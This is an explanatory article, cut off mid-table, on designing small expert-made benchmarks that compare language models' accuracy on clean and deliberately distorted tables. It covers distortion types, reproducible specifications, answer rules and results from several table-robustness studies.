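# Building small expert-made benchmarks that test language models on clean and corrupted versions of the same problem

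## What a comparison of clean and corrupted inputs measures

Language models answer questions about spreadsheets, database exports and tables copied from the web, many of which are damaged. Converting a PDF to Excel can shift a row sideways, and a web scraper can attach a heading to the wrong column. People often notice such faults and mentally correct them before reading off a number. To test whether a model does the same, researchers ask it each question twice, once with a clean table and once with a damaged copy, and compare its accuracy on the two versions. Experts make many of these tests by hand, and some contain only a few dozen questions. Researchers also use this design for images, mathematics and medical questions, editing the picture or the wording of the problem.

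### One table, one question, one slip

A table of the Summer Olympics gives a small example. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) uses it to introduce its collection of questions about Wikipedia tables. The table's first three rows are below, with an added column on the right that shows the Nations figures shifted by one row.

| Year | City | Country | Nations | Nations, after the slip |
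|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Athens | Greece | 14 | |
| 1900 | Paris | France | 24 | 14 |
| 1904 | St. Louis | USA | 12 | 24 |
| | | | | 12 |

Suppose the question is which city first hosted Games with at least 20 nations. On the original figures, the answer is Paris, with 24. A reader who has only the slipped column looks for the first number that is 20 or more and answers St. Louis. The method is sound, but the slip has put 24 in the wrong row. A computer program that did the same would raise no error, because 24 is a valid entry in a column of numbers. An empty cell beside 1896 and a 12 at the bottom with no year or city are signs of the slip. A reader who connects them can move the column back up and get Paris.

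*Table question answering* is answering a plain-language question from the contents of a given table. Pasupat and Liang required only that a person be able to answer each question from the table alone. The *clean table* (some papers write "canonical") is the well-formed original. The slip is a *distortion*, a specified, patterned change that corrupts a table. It differs from random noise because it keeps every figure and moves them all by the same amount. If someone overwrote the 24 with an arbitrary number, nobody could recover Paris from the table. A *pair* is one question asked about both the clean table and a corrupted version.

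Scoring often uses *exact match*, which accepts only an answer identical to the key after normalisation, the removal of trivial differences such as capitals and spacing. This can be harsh on partly correct answers. In the full Olympic table, 2008 and 2012 tie for the most nations, with 204 each, and the key lists both years. After the slip in the Nations column, 2008 shows the 201 that belongs to 2004, so a reader who misses the fault answers 2012 alone and gets no credit. A slip in Nations can't change the answers to some other questions, such as the year in which Greece last held the Games, which depends only on the Year and Country columns.

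The *accuracy drop* is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, in percentage points. If a model answers 45 of 50 questions correctly with clean tables and 33 with corrupted ones, its accuracy falls from 90% to 66%, a drop of 24 points.

### Fragility and inability

If the benchmark had only the corrupted tables and a model scored 40% on them, the model might work well on clean tables but make mistakes when they are corrupted. Or it might be unable to count, sort and subtract on any table, in which case the corruption would have little to do with the score.

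A ranking by corrupted scores can even come out the wrong way round. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *RobuT*, built 143,477 pairs from existing table questions and ran several models on both halves. When they shuffled the rows of the tables, TAPEX, a model trained specifically for tables, fell from 56.9% to 45.7%, while the general-purpose GPT-3 fell from 42.9% to 38.5%. On the shuffled tables alone TAPEX looks better by seven points. The clean scores reveal that shuffling cost TAPEX 11.2 points and GPT-3 only 4.4, so GPT-3 was the weaker reader of tables and also the steadier one. (The GPT-3 figures rest on 200 sampled questions for each kind of change, so they are rough.)

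The clean score must come from the same questions as the corrupted score. Zhao and colleagues could split a compound column only in tables that had one, and could abbreviate a heading only where a suitable abbreviation existed, so each kind of change had its own subset of questions, and some subsets were easier than others. TAPAS, another table model, scored 42.5% on tables with split columns and 35.1% on tables with abbreviated headings. Compared with its 48.3% on the whole development set, those scores suggest losses of 5.8 and 13.2 points, but compared with its scores on the same questions with unaltered tables, the losses are 8.4 and 8.3 points. Nearly all of the apparent difference between the two changes came from which questions were in each subset.

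Pairs also let an evaluator track individual answers. When rows were shuffled, TAPAS's accuracy fell by 7.4 points, but only 74.8% of its previously correct answers stayed correct. These figures imply that answers that went from right to wrong lowered accuracy by about twelve points and answers that went from wrong to right raised it by nearly five, leaving the net drop.

### Where the design comes from

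Researchers in image recognition worked out a graded form of the comparison. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and damaged them with 15 kinds of corruption, among them noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They named the result ImageNet-C. An evaluator first measures a classifier's error rate on the clean images, then its error rate *E* for every corruption *c* at every severity *s*. Because fog tends to hide an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a fixed yardstick:

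$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

They average this over the 15 corruptions and express it as a percentage, so that AlexNet stands at 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a newer network, came out at 76.7, which looks like a gain in robustness. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative measure, which subtracts each network's clean error before the division:

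$$Relative\ CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{clean})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{AlexNet}_{s,c} - E^{AlexNet}_{clean})}$$

They found negligible change on this measure from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks recognised more objects overall, but corruption still reduced their accuracy by about as much.

Adding fog to a photograph of a toucan does not change the right answer, so a program can do it without anyone having to work out the answer again. Edits to text are harder to automate because they can change the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), specialists, mostly the people who had made the datasets, edited test items from ten language datasets by hand. Their edits were small and typically changed the right answer. For example, a true sentence about two dogs in a pair of photographs becomes false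 when "dogs" is changed to "cats". On 947 edited questions from DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a strong model of the time scored 54.2, compared with 79.9 on the original test.

A drop like that may also occur because the edited items are harder for everyone. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of the datasets by taking the test themselves, with nobody answering items they had written. On film reviews, the human testers lost 0.4 points and the model lost 9.6, so harder items explain little of the model's drop. On Quoref, which tests tracking who is who in a passage, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so some of the model's drop may well come from harder items. Gardner and colleagues also conceded that such sets have only negative predictive power. Errors on the edited items reveal a gap in a model's abilities, but success on them cannot confirm that the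 gap is absent, since no annotator can write every relevant edit.

RobuT applied expert editing to tables. Fifteen graduate students spent about 30 days making ten kinds of change to headings, table contents and questions, such as renaming a "runner-up" column "second place" or splitting a football "Score" into home and away scores. The answers had to stay the same, so Zhao and colleagues left out questions about position, such as which region comes last in the table, when they shuffled rows. They also left the original cell values alone, because changing them might change the answer and would take longer to annotate. The edited tables are therefore still correct, but arranged or worded differently.

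Later benchmarks damage the data itself. *RADAR* (2025) introduces missing cells, bad values and contradictions into clean tables, so a model has to clean the data before it can compute the answer. *TrustDABench* (2026) pairs original data files with altered ones, and a language model judge inspects both versions without access to the plan for the alterations.

### The Microsoft benchmark of distorted tables

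*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) studies tables that are wrong but repairable. Two domain experts produced the first version, the *50-item set* of January 2026, in about five working days. They wrote simple questions over compact tables, 19.1 rows long on average, and then distorted each table in a way that a person could easily detect and undo. Twenty-two of the distortions are semantic, which disrupt the meaning of a label or value, and 28 are structural, which move cells out of alignment. The right answer is the same before and after the distortion. A rebuilt version from later in 2026, the *506-item set*, uses 316 tables from WikiTableQuestions.

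One item in the 50-item set resembles the Olympic example. A table lists cities with their populations in 2000 and 2010, and the question is which three grew most. The 2010 values are shifted up one row, so Antigo appears to grow from 8,560 people to 72,623 while Appleton appears to fall from 70,087 to 2,925. A reader who subtracts without noticing the shift will name Antigo, Beaver Dam and Bayfield. The correct answer is Beloit, Baraboo and Appleton, which has no cities in common with the first.

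WikiTableQuestions (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) is the source of the 506-item set and of some tables in the 50-item set. It holds 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables, picked at random from those with at least 8 rows and 5 columns. Paid online workers wrote the questions, and workers in a separate task answered them from the tables. Pasupat and Liang kept only answers on which at least two workers agreed, which left about 69% of the questions. A distorted set built from this collection therefore starts with real tables and answers that have already passed one check, though that check covers only the clean version in each pair.

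### Why people build small sets, and what they give up

Expert time is scarce, and the amount needed varies widely with the material. Most of Gardner and colleagues' edits took one to three minutes each, or roughly a person-week per thousand, but edits to sentence-parsing items took 15 minutes. The 50-item set was slower still. If both experts worked on it throughout, each finished about five items a day. Checking also takes time. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that two experts needed about 24 minutes per problem to solve samples of machine-generated problems in machine learning and finance and compare their answers with the key. At that pace, one person would check 50 items in 20 hours and 506 items in about five working weeks, though a lookup in a short table should be quicker than a machine learning problem.

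Models can write the edits for much less money than people can. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of 100 human-made edits at $30 to $100, depending on the kind, and the cost of 100 machine-made edits at $1.50 to $8.50. For renamed headings, evaluators gave a good rating to 95.5% of the human-made edits and 90.0% of the machine-made ones, but for split columns the figures were 90.0% and 63.5%. The machine-made edits came from GPT-3-era models, and the gap may have narrowed since. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* reports lower error rates in its generated problems than the 5% and 6.5% that other researchers had found in two well-known human-made tests.

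In a small set, experts can also check every item closely. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) lists removing mislabelled items as an established way to make a benchmark more valid. A paired test gives experts another reason to check, because a distortion can accidentally destroy information that the question needs. Even a perfectly careful model will then fail the corrupted version, and the failure will be mistaken for fragility. In a set of 50, one such item can add two percentage points to the accuracy drop.

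The cost of running the models can also limit the number of questions. Zhao and colleagues tested the GPT models on 200 questions per kind of change instead of the full set because of their budget. Dutta and colleagues report 21 combinations of model, input format and tool access. They test each one on the clean tables, the distorted tables, and the distorted tables again with a warning in the prompt. At three attempts per question, this makes 9,450 answers for 50 items, and the same grid over 506 items would take more than 95,000. *SparseEval* (2026) addresses this cost by selecting and weighting a few representative items from a large existing benchmark, but experts who write a set of 50 items by hand have no larger pool to select from.

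Builders of small benchmarks are fairly open about the limits of their work. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, has 200 carefully curated items because its makers preferred them to a larger number of weaker ones. They accept that the small size limits statistical power and perhaps the ability to tell models apart. Two curators made all the judgements about familiarity and difficulty, so the selection partly reflects their taste. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge a loss of breadth. Their tables are small, their questions are simple, and each table has one distortion that leaves the cell contents intact. Tables in actual use are often larger and noisier, with several interacting errors.

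## Specifying the distortions

The instruction "shift a column by one row" can be followed in several ways. In the population table from the 50-item set, the heading moved up with the figures, so Abbotsford's 2010 population sits in the row where the other columns have their names, and Blair, the last city, has a blank. In the Olympic example, the heading stayed in place, the figures moved down, and the surplus 12 formed a new row at the bottom. Someone else might delete the 12 or move it to the top of the column. Deleting it would remove a number that readers couldn't recover. Moving it to the top would leave neither a blank nor a surplus, so readers could detect the error only from the implausible figures.

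For others to reproduce a distortion, its specification must state the operation (what happens to the cells), the place (which cells), the extent (how far they move or how many change) and the condition (what must be true of the table and question before anyone applies it). Here is one for a vertical shift. It takes a table, a question with its answer key, a column *c* and a displacement of *k* rows, where a positive *k* means down.

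1. Check that the question needs column *c* together with some other column. If it does not, choose another column.
2. Add |*k*| empty rows to the table, at the bottom if *k* is positive and at the top if it is negative.
3. Move every value in column *c* by *k* rows. Leave its heading and all other columns where they are.
4. Leave the vacated cells empty.
5. Answer the question from the new table as a reader would who noticed nothing. If the result equals the key, discard the pair.
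6. Move the column back and delete the added rows. If the result differs from the clean table in any cell, discard the pair.
7. Store *c*, *k* and the list of moved cells with the pair.

Step 5 is easy to leave out. Suppose the Nations column shifts down one row (*k* = 1). Asked which city first hosted at least 20 nations, the careless reader answers St. Louis instead of Paris, so the pair is usable. But if the question is how many nations the best-attended of the three Games had, the answer is 24 before and after the shift, which makes the pair useless. In general, if $x_i$ is another column's entry in row *i* and $y_i$ is the entry in column *c*, the shift replaces each pairing $(x_i, y_i)$ with $(x_i, y_{i-k})$ but keeps the list of *y* values. The answer can therefore change for any question that matches a *y* to a particular row, while a maximum or a total over the whole column stays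 the same. An average depends on how the reader computes it. The column totals 50, or 16.7 for each of the three Games, but a program that divides by the four rows now in the table gets 12.5.

A *consequential distortion* leads a reader who misses it to a wrong answer. For example, one timesheet in the 50-item set has 20 entries, two of which sit one cell too far to the right, and the question is how many employees worked overtime. In the two displaced rows, the hours worked, 7.5 and 8, land in the overtime column. Dutta and colleagues print a script that GPT-5 wrote for this table, which counts the employees with a positive number in that column. The script raises no error and returns ten, but the right answer is eight.

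Another item that Dutta and colleagues print fails the test in step 5. Its table lists 25 shipments under the headings "Volume (in Kg)" and "Weight (in M3)", and the question asks which three destinations received the highest total weight. Adding up the kilograms gives Singapore 183.1, Sydney 123.7 and London 69.0. A reader who trusts the word "Weight" adds up the cubic metres instead and gets 1.085, 0.421 and 0.404 for the same cities in the same order. A model can therefore score a point on this item whether or not it detects the error. Dutta and colleagues tried to place the distortions in the 506-item set where they would affect the answer, but acknowledge that some fall outside the cells a question needs.

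### The nine types

The 506-item set uses nine types of distortion. The short examples below illustrate them but are not items from the set. A slash marks the boundary between two cells.

| Type | Clean | Distorted | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread characters | 1900 | 19OO (two letters O) | Letters in a column of years |
| Stray characters | Paris | Par#is | A symbol that no city name contains |
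| Label mismatch | City: Athens / Country: Greece | Country: Athens / City: Greece | Greece is not a city |
| Swapped decimal separators | 1,831 residents | 1.831 residents | A fraction of a resident |
| Vertical shift | 1896: 14, 1900: 24 | 1896: blank, 1900: 14 | A blank at the top and a surplus at the bottom |
| Horizontal shift | 1900 / Paris / France / 24 | blank / 1900 / Paris / France / 24 | A year under "City" |
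| Merged content | Paris / France | Paris France / blank | Two facts in one cell |
| Split content | St. Louis / USA | St. / Louis / USA | One cell too many in the row |
| Injected footnotes | 24 | 24 [3] | A marker in a column of plain numbers |

In the 50-item set, 12 of the 28 structural items move rows sideways, 11 move columns up or down, and five do something else.

Each type of distortion needs its own details, including, for a horizontal shift, the cell where the displacement begins. In an order list from the 50-item set, four of the 24 rows are out of line. Two are shifted from the first cell onward and two from the fourth. The question is which product sold the most units. All four displaced rows are sales of coffee beans, so a reader who skips them counts 11 units of coffee and answers office chairs, which sold 22. The correct answer is coffee beans, which total 29 units when the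 displaced rows are included.

When a distortion merges two values, the boundary between them must still be findable. "Paris France" is easy to split, but if 24 and 14 become 2414, nobody can be sure where the first number ends. Swapping decimal and thousands separators does the most harm in a column with numbers of different lengths. In the population table, Adams had 1,831 residents in 2000 and Alma had 942. If the swap changes Adams's figure to 1.831 and leaves Alma's unchanged, Alma appears to be about 500 times as large as Adams. But writing a volume of 0.078 cubic metres as 0,078 would mislead hardly anyone.

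Mismatched labels are fairest when the table itself shows that they are wrong. Dutta and colleagues print a medal table with the headings "Gold" and "Total" swapped, so the Netherlands seems to have 28 golds but only 20 medals in total. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, and 20, 8 and 0 add up to 28. With the headings corrected, Italy leads by 29 medals to 28. The shipment table has no such internal check, so a reader can spot the error only by knowing that parcels don't usually have a volume of 20 cubic metres.

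### Distortion and noise

Dutta and colleagues treat noise as what ordinary preprocessing removes when it normalises values under a fixed schema (the plan of which column holds what), and distortion as what disrupts the schema itself. Five of their nine types fit this definition of distortion well: label mismatch, the two shifts, merging and splitting. The other four fit badly because they leave every value under its proper heading. They are a letter O in place of a zero in 1900, a stray symbol, a swapped separator and a footnote marker inside a cell, and a short cleaning script can deal with any of them. Dutta and colleagues themselves describe stray characters as random noise.

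A better way to divide the distortions is by whether a reader who knows the possible kinds of change can recover the clean table. The slipped Nations column has one sensible original, while an overwritten figure could have been any plausible number. The character-level types can fall on either side, depending on the condition in the specification. "Par#is" has one source, but if the stray character is a digit and 24 becomes 247, the result is a valid number and the reader can't recover the original. Similarly, a reader can tell that 19OO is a misreading, but not that 21 was misread from 24.

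*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 types of error for relational databases. It separates *data errors*, where the stored value differs from the real-world one, from *error indicators*, such as outliers or broken rules, which suggest an error but need someone's judgement. A person or model with only the distorted table sees indicators and has to infer the error. The blank beside 1896 and Antigo's implausible growth are both indicators. A maker of pairs can therefore record the indicators for every item, and an item that has none belongs with the noise.

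### Changes that leave the table correct

Reordering rows or columns, replacing a value with an equivalent one, and reshaping the table keep the facts intact, as the edits in RobuT did, so the model has nothing to repair. If performance drops after such a change, that suggests the model depends on layout or wording. A drop after a distortion may have the same cause, since a shifted table also looks unfamiliar, but the model may just as well have failed to notice or fix the fault.

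Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic set of such changes in *FREB-TQA*. They drew 8,590 questions from four existing collections and produced 75,205 altered instances. For questions answered by a single cell, they shuffled all rows or all columns, moved the row or column with the answer to a chosen part of the table, or transposed the table, swapping its rows and columns. The systems they tested are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest. Transposing lowered scores by far the most. TAPAS fell by 61.0 points from a clean score of 71.8%, and GPT-3.5, with almost the same clean score, fell by 17.3. TAPAS still lost 46.8 points after additional training on transposed tables. Shuffling had a smaller effect. On the questions from WikiTableQuestions, GPT-3.5 lost 0.6 points when rows were shuffled and 7.3 when columns were.

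Zhou and colleagues also specified which questions their distortions could be applied to. Like Zhao and colleagues, they excluded questions about position, in their case by removing every question that contained one of 13 words, including "first", "last", "next" and "above". This removed about 10% of the WikiTableQuestions items. The filter is easy to reproduce but crude. It would discard the question of which city first hosted at least 20 nations, although "first" there refers to the year and no reordering can change the answer. It would also keep a question about the final entry in a list.

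In another part of the benchmark, three annotators edited one or two values per question by hand, once so that the answer changed and once so that it stayed the same. For example, if one candidate has 15 votes and another has 4, raising the 4 to 361 changes who has the most votes, while raising the 15 to 1,500 doesn't. Both edited tables are still well formed. Their figures are no longer factually correct, but the question is only about the table, so the model should accept them as given, which it should not do with a distorted table. On WikiTableQuestions items, 23.2% of GPT-3.5's results switched between right and wrong after edits that changed the answer, compared with 8.8% after edits that didn't.

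Benchmark designers have to decide whether a value written in a different form is a harmless variant or a fault. Most people read "50k" as 50,000 and "Mgr." as "Manager", but both entries count as incorrect in the example database that Bhadauria and colleagues use, because they differ from the values the database should hold. The decision depends on whether the intended reader is a person or a program.

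Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, compared harmless and harmful changes. They made three kinds of change, using template-based questions over one or several tables. For missing values, they deleted one cell that the question needed and recomputed the answer key, counting the missing value as zero. For duplicates, they copied random rows to random places and expected the model to ignore the copies. For structural variation, they shuffled rows and columns. A larger language model judged the answers. The results below are percentages before and after each change for two small models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters.

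| Change | Task | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Sum | 16 → 8 | 13 → 16 |
| Missing value | Average | 17 → 11 | 11 → 19 |
| Duplicate rows | Sum | 41 → 20 | 30 → 31 |
| Duplicate rows | Average | 36 → 17 | 36 → 20 |
| Shuffled columns | Sum | 41 → 30 | 30 → 28 |
| Shuffled columns | Average | 36 → 28 | 36 → 32 |

Duplicates lowered Llama's accuracy about twice as much as reordering did. The missing-value results aren't comparable with the rest because they come from larger tables, on which both models were already failing most of the time. When a needed value was absent, Qwen's accuracy on simple lookups even rose, from 29% to 43%, and Wolff and Hulsebos suggest that the judge accepted its refusals to answer as correct. Deleting the value had in effect turned the question into a different, easier one. Counting the missing value as zero is also a problem. If the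 24 is missing from the three Olympic figures, the average is 8.7 with a zero in its place and 13 with that year left out, and most analysts would prefer 13.

Wolff and Hulsebos also recorded whether a model mentioned the fault. Both models mentioned it in 44% to 60% of cases with missing values, but in only 6% to 27% of cases with duplicates. Finding a duplicate requires comparing rows that may be far apart, whereas an empty cell is visible on its own. A duplicate also may not be an error, since two identical sales can both be real.

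### How close the faults are to real ones

Dutta and colleagues name optical character recognition, PDF conversion and web scraping as causes of errors, but don't report how often each produces a shifted column or a misread digit. Bhadauria and colleagues call data errors widespread but also give no rates for extracted tables. *MechDetect* (2025), a method for working out how errors arise, notes that surprisingly few studies examine the mechanisms behind errors in tabular data.

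Without such rates, the mix of types in a benchmark reflects its makers' choice, and the overall drop changes with the mix. Suppose a model loses nothing on horizontal shifts and 70 points on vertical ones. Its average loss on shifts would be 33 points with the 50-item set's 12 horizontal and 11 vertical items, but 9 points with 20 and 3. Readers can't use either figure to predict how the model would perform on an office's own spreadsheets unless someone has counted the faults there.

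Software for injecting errors makes some of these choices explicit. tab_err, a Python library, builds an error model from an error type, an error rate and a mechanism, which correspond roughly to the operation, the extent and the place. It returns the damaged data with a mask that marks every changed cell. Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026) explain the library's three mechanisms in *CURED*, a web demonstration of it. The mechanisms generalise a classic theory of missing data. The chance of an error in a cell can be independent of the data, depend on another column, or depend on the values in the damaged column itself. In the Olympic table, the first mechanism would make every Nations figure equally likely to be wrong. Under the second, figures from early years might be wrong more often, perhaps because someone typed them from old print. Under the third, three-digit figures might lose a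 digit more often than two-digit ones.

The error mechanism can matter even when the errors are equally easy to find. Chandler and colleagues ran an automatic cleaning method on data with injected errors, and it caught about 65% of them under all three mechanisms. But cleaning improved performance on a later prediction task by 3.5% when the errors depended on another column and by only 0.7% when they occurred at random.

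tab_err covers the character-level part of the nine types fairly well. Its error types include typos, wrong units, text garbled by a wrong encoding, extraneous strings and rearranged parts of a compound value. But each type takes one column and gives back that column, so a row that slides sideways across several columns doesn't fit the scheme, and a benchmark maker would have to program it separately. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) takes a different route and trains a language model on 12 real datasets from 10 domains to produce realistic errors. That should bring the faults closer to practice. The cost is that the rule now lies in the model's weights, and someone has to work out afterwards what changed and whether it touches the answer.

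Expert-made pairs differ from all three mechanisms in that the experts choose which cells to damage with the question in mind, whereas errors in real tables arise before anyone asks a question. Most real errors will therefore miss the cells that a given question needs. If one damaged table in ten has an error in a cell the question needs, and the errors in the other nine do no harm, a 24-point drop on consequential distortions, which is what the benchmark measures, corresponds to an average drop of 2.4 points across all damaged tables.

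### One fault or several, mild or severe

The cause of a new error is fairly clear when each table has only one fault, as in the Microsoft benchmark, but two faults can hide each other. A blank at the top of a column is a good clue that the column was shifted. Once a second distortion blanks five more cells in that column, though, the first blank looks like another missing value. The order of the distortions also matters. Shifting the Nations column down and then merging it with Country makes the row for 1900 read "France 14", whereas merging first and then shifting the merged column makes it read "Greece 14".

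Nine types make 72 ordered pairs of different types. The 50-item set could not include each pair even once, and the 506-item set would have about seven items for each. A small benchmark could instead pick one or two combinations that people actually meet, say a PDF conversion that splits a cell and thereby pushes the rest of the row sideways. For every question it would then need four tables: clean, with fault A, with fault B, and with both. The extra loss from the combination is

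$$I = D_{AB} - (D_A + D_B)$$

where each *D* is the accuracy drop from the clean table. If A costs 10 points, B costs 15 and both together cost 40, then 15 points come from the interaction. (The sum stops being a sensible yardstick when accuracy is already near zero and has little further to fall.) A table with both faults but no single-fault versions could only show that the model failed.

Severity is harder to grade for tables than for the photographs in ImageNet-C, where more fog hides more of the object. In the three-row Olympic table, moving the Nations column down by one row leads a careless reader to answer St. Louis, which is wrong but looks plausible. Moving it by two rows leaves only the figure 14 beside a named city, so no city reaches 20 and the reader has a reason to look again. The larger shift does more damage but is also easier to notice, so a model's accuracy could go up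 or down as *k* increases. A severity scale for tables would therefore have to record both how wrong the careless answer becomes and how many clues the fault leaves.

Table length also complicates comparisons of severity, since a one-column shift through 200 rows displaces more values than one through 20. Wolff and Hulsebos found that, on undistorted tables, Llama 3.1 answered 76% of simple lookups when the tables took up about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and 12.5% at about 8,000. A mild distortion in a long table could easily look worse than a severe one in a short table, so grades of severity need to be versions of the same table with the same question. For shifts, the procedure above makes these versions easy to produce by setting *k* to 1, 2 and 3, but steps 5 and 6 have to be repeated each time, because a larger shift can make the careless answer match the right one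 again.

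## Fixing the right answer after corruption

Anyone who corrupts a table for a benchmark must also decide which answer counts as correct afterwards. This decision is the benchmark's *answer rule*. If a reader can undo the damage, as with a shifted column, the answer from the clean table still holds. Otherwise, a model could give that answer only by luck. Benchmarks use three answer rules. Under the original-answer rule, the answer from the clean table remains correct. Under the repair rule, the correct answer is based on the table after a repair specified in the benchmark. Under the refusal rule, the table no longer supports any answer, so the model should refuse or ask for clarification.

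### One cell, three rules

The three-row Olympic table can illustrate all of them. It lists 14 nations for 1896, 24 for 1900 and 12 for 1904. If the question asks for the average number of nations per Games, the answer on the clean table is 16.7. Each line below shows a different way to damage the entry for 1900.

| Entry for 1900 | Answer rule | Right answer | Careless result |
|---|---|---|---|
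| 24 [3] | Original answer | 16.7 | 89.7, from reading the entry as 243 |
| −1 | Repair (drop the row) | 13 | 8.3 |
| 24 in one row, 28 in a second row for 1900 | Refusal | None | 19.5, the average of all four rows |

The footnote marker leaves the 24 intact, so a reader can remove it and get 16.7. A reader can also tell that −1 is wrong, because the number of nations can't be negative, but can't tell what value it replaced. The benchmark therefore has to specify a repair. If the repair is to drop the row, the answer becomes 13, the average of the other two figures. When two rows give different figures for the same Games, the average is either 16.7 or 18, and the table doesn't show which is correct.

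An empty cell could go under either of the last two rules, so two benchmarks can score the same response in opposite ways. *RADAR* requires the model to drop a row if it can't work out the missing value, so 13 is correct. *TrustDABench* treats a question as unanswerable if the values needed to answer it are blank, so 13 would be wrong.

The Microsoft benchmark uses the original-answer rule, which takes the least work of the three because both versions of the table share one answer key. It works only if a reader can completely undo the distortion. The other two rules allow damage that destroys information, but require more work on the answer key.

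### Computing the answer from a repaired table

*RADAR* puts the repair rule into code. For each question *Q*, experts wrote an answer function *f*, a short program that computes the answer from a table. They also wrote a perturbation function *g* for each kind of fault that the table allowed. Given the clean table *T*, this function returns two new tables:

$$g(T, Q) = (T_p, T_r)$$

The model sees the perturbed table $T_p$. The recovered table $T_r$ is what remains after a correct clean-up, which may overwrite bad cells, remove rows or both. The answer key is

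$$A = f(Q, T_r)$$

and the model passes if its answer from $T_p$ equals *A*. Each perturbation must also make $f(Q, T_p)$ wrong or undefined, for instance by crashing the program. This is the same safeguard as step 5 of the procedure for vertical shifts.

A small table of taxi rides from the paper shows how dropping a row changes the correct answer. Three rides cost $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75 and cover 5.3, 8.2 and 7.0 miles, so the average fare per mile is $3.55. If the third fare is corrupted to −1, a program that uses that value anyway returns $2.13. Nobody can recover the true fare, so the repair removes the ride and the correct answer becomes $3.27, which differs from both the clean answer and the one computed with −1.

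In other cases the recovered table is identical to the clean one, so the repair rule gives the original answer. One table lists the age gaps between film couples. For *An American in Paris*, the damaged version has a gap of 105 years, but the same row has the actors' birth years, 1912 and 1931, so the correct gap is 19.

Twelve data scientists with graduate degrees supplied the tables and questions. They looked for public datasets with at least 500 rows and ideally 20 columns, and cleaned them before anyone added new faults. The result was 53 tasks from 27 source tables in nine fields, including health, education and business. Each of the 260 perturbation functions alters at least one cell and at most 10% of the rows. The functions work on tables of any length, so they could be run on versions with 5, 10 or 20 columns and from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. This produced 2,980 instances, though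 they come from only 53 questions.

The faults are of five types:

- Missing data are empty cells.
- Bad values are obvious errors or placeholders, such as −1, 9999 or "TEST".
- Outliers are implausible extremes, such as a resting heart rate of 220.
- Inconsistent formatting mixes ways of writing the same value, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22".
- Inconsistent logic is a contradiction between cells, such as an end time before the start time.

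The main comparison used one version of each table, with 10 columns and about 8,000 tokens. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers from three models from spring 2025 that could run Python on the tables.

| Table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Missing data | 50.9 | 73.6 | 37.7 |
| Bad values | 54.7 | 54.7 | 41.5 |
| Outliers | 83.3 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
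| Inconsistent formatting | 79.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Inconsistent logic | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.4 |

The paper's introduction gives o4-mini's loss on perturbed tables as 59%, but 59 points is its loss on inconsistent logic alone. Its average loss across the five types of perturbation is 38 points. Scores on clean tables also predict scores on perturbed tables poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest of the three models on clean tables but the strongest on missing data and inconsistent logic.

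The prompt listed all five types with examples and told the model to correct flawed data where it reasonably could and otherwise discard the row, so lack of warning can't explain these losses. A benchmark with a repair rule needs to state it in the prompt, as this one did. Otherwise a model that notices the fault and fixes it in another sensible way will lose the point.

Models with code did better when the right repair was to drop a row than when they had to work out a value from other cells. With code, o4-mini was right 67.6% of the time on the 105 instances that required dropping rows and 44.8% of the time on the 102 that required deriving a value. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.7% and 31.4%. Without code, o4-mini did about equally well on both. The makers looked through the models' transcripts and found that code let them apply generic routines, such as dropping every row with a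 blank, without identifying the fault.

A routine like that can produce the right answer without detecting the corruption. The models used pandas, a Python library that skips blanks when it averages a column of numbers. Given the Olympic table with an empty cell for 1900, pandas returns 13, the repaired answer, whether or not the model has detected the gap. *RADAR* guards against this partly by storing every cell as text, so that a calculation on an uncleaned column may fail. But a model that routinely converts the column to numbers will still get the repaired answer without having to detect the blank.

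Deriving a value requires comparing columns. In one table of long-distance races, a runner started at 08:00 and took 25 hours and 31 minutes, so he finished at 09:31 the next morning, but the corrupted table gives his finish time as 21:31. Asked how many runners finished between midnight and noon, o3-mini counted from the finish column alone and left him out, although his start and elapsed times were in the same row.

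### Tables that support no answer

The makers of *TrustDABench* think of an analysis as a path from the question to the answer, in which each step needs some evidence from the data. For the Olympic average, the steps might be to find the Nations column, read one figure for each Games, add them up and divide by three. At step *k*, $F_k$ is 1 if the evidence that the step needs is accurate, sufficient and consistent, and 0 if it isn't. $R_k$ is 1 if the model can carry out the step correctly, and 0 if it can't. The model can reach the right answer only if

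$$\prod_{k} F_k R_k = 1$$

which requires every factor to be 1. With two conflicting rows for 1900, *F* is 0 at the step that reads one figure per Games, so even a perfect analyst has no supported answer to give. If a change leaves every *F* at 1, the original answer stands, and a wrong answer points to the model's side of the product.

The benchmark therefore uses two answer rules. Seven kinds of change, called operators, remove the support for an answer, and the right response is then a refusal or a request for clarification that identifies the problem.

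| Change | What it does | Items |
|---|---|---|
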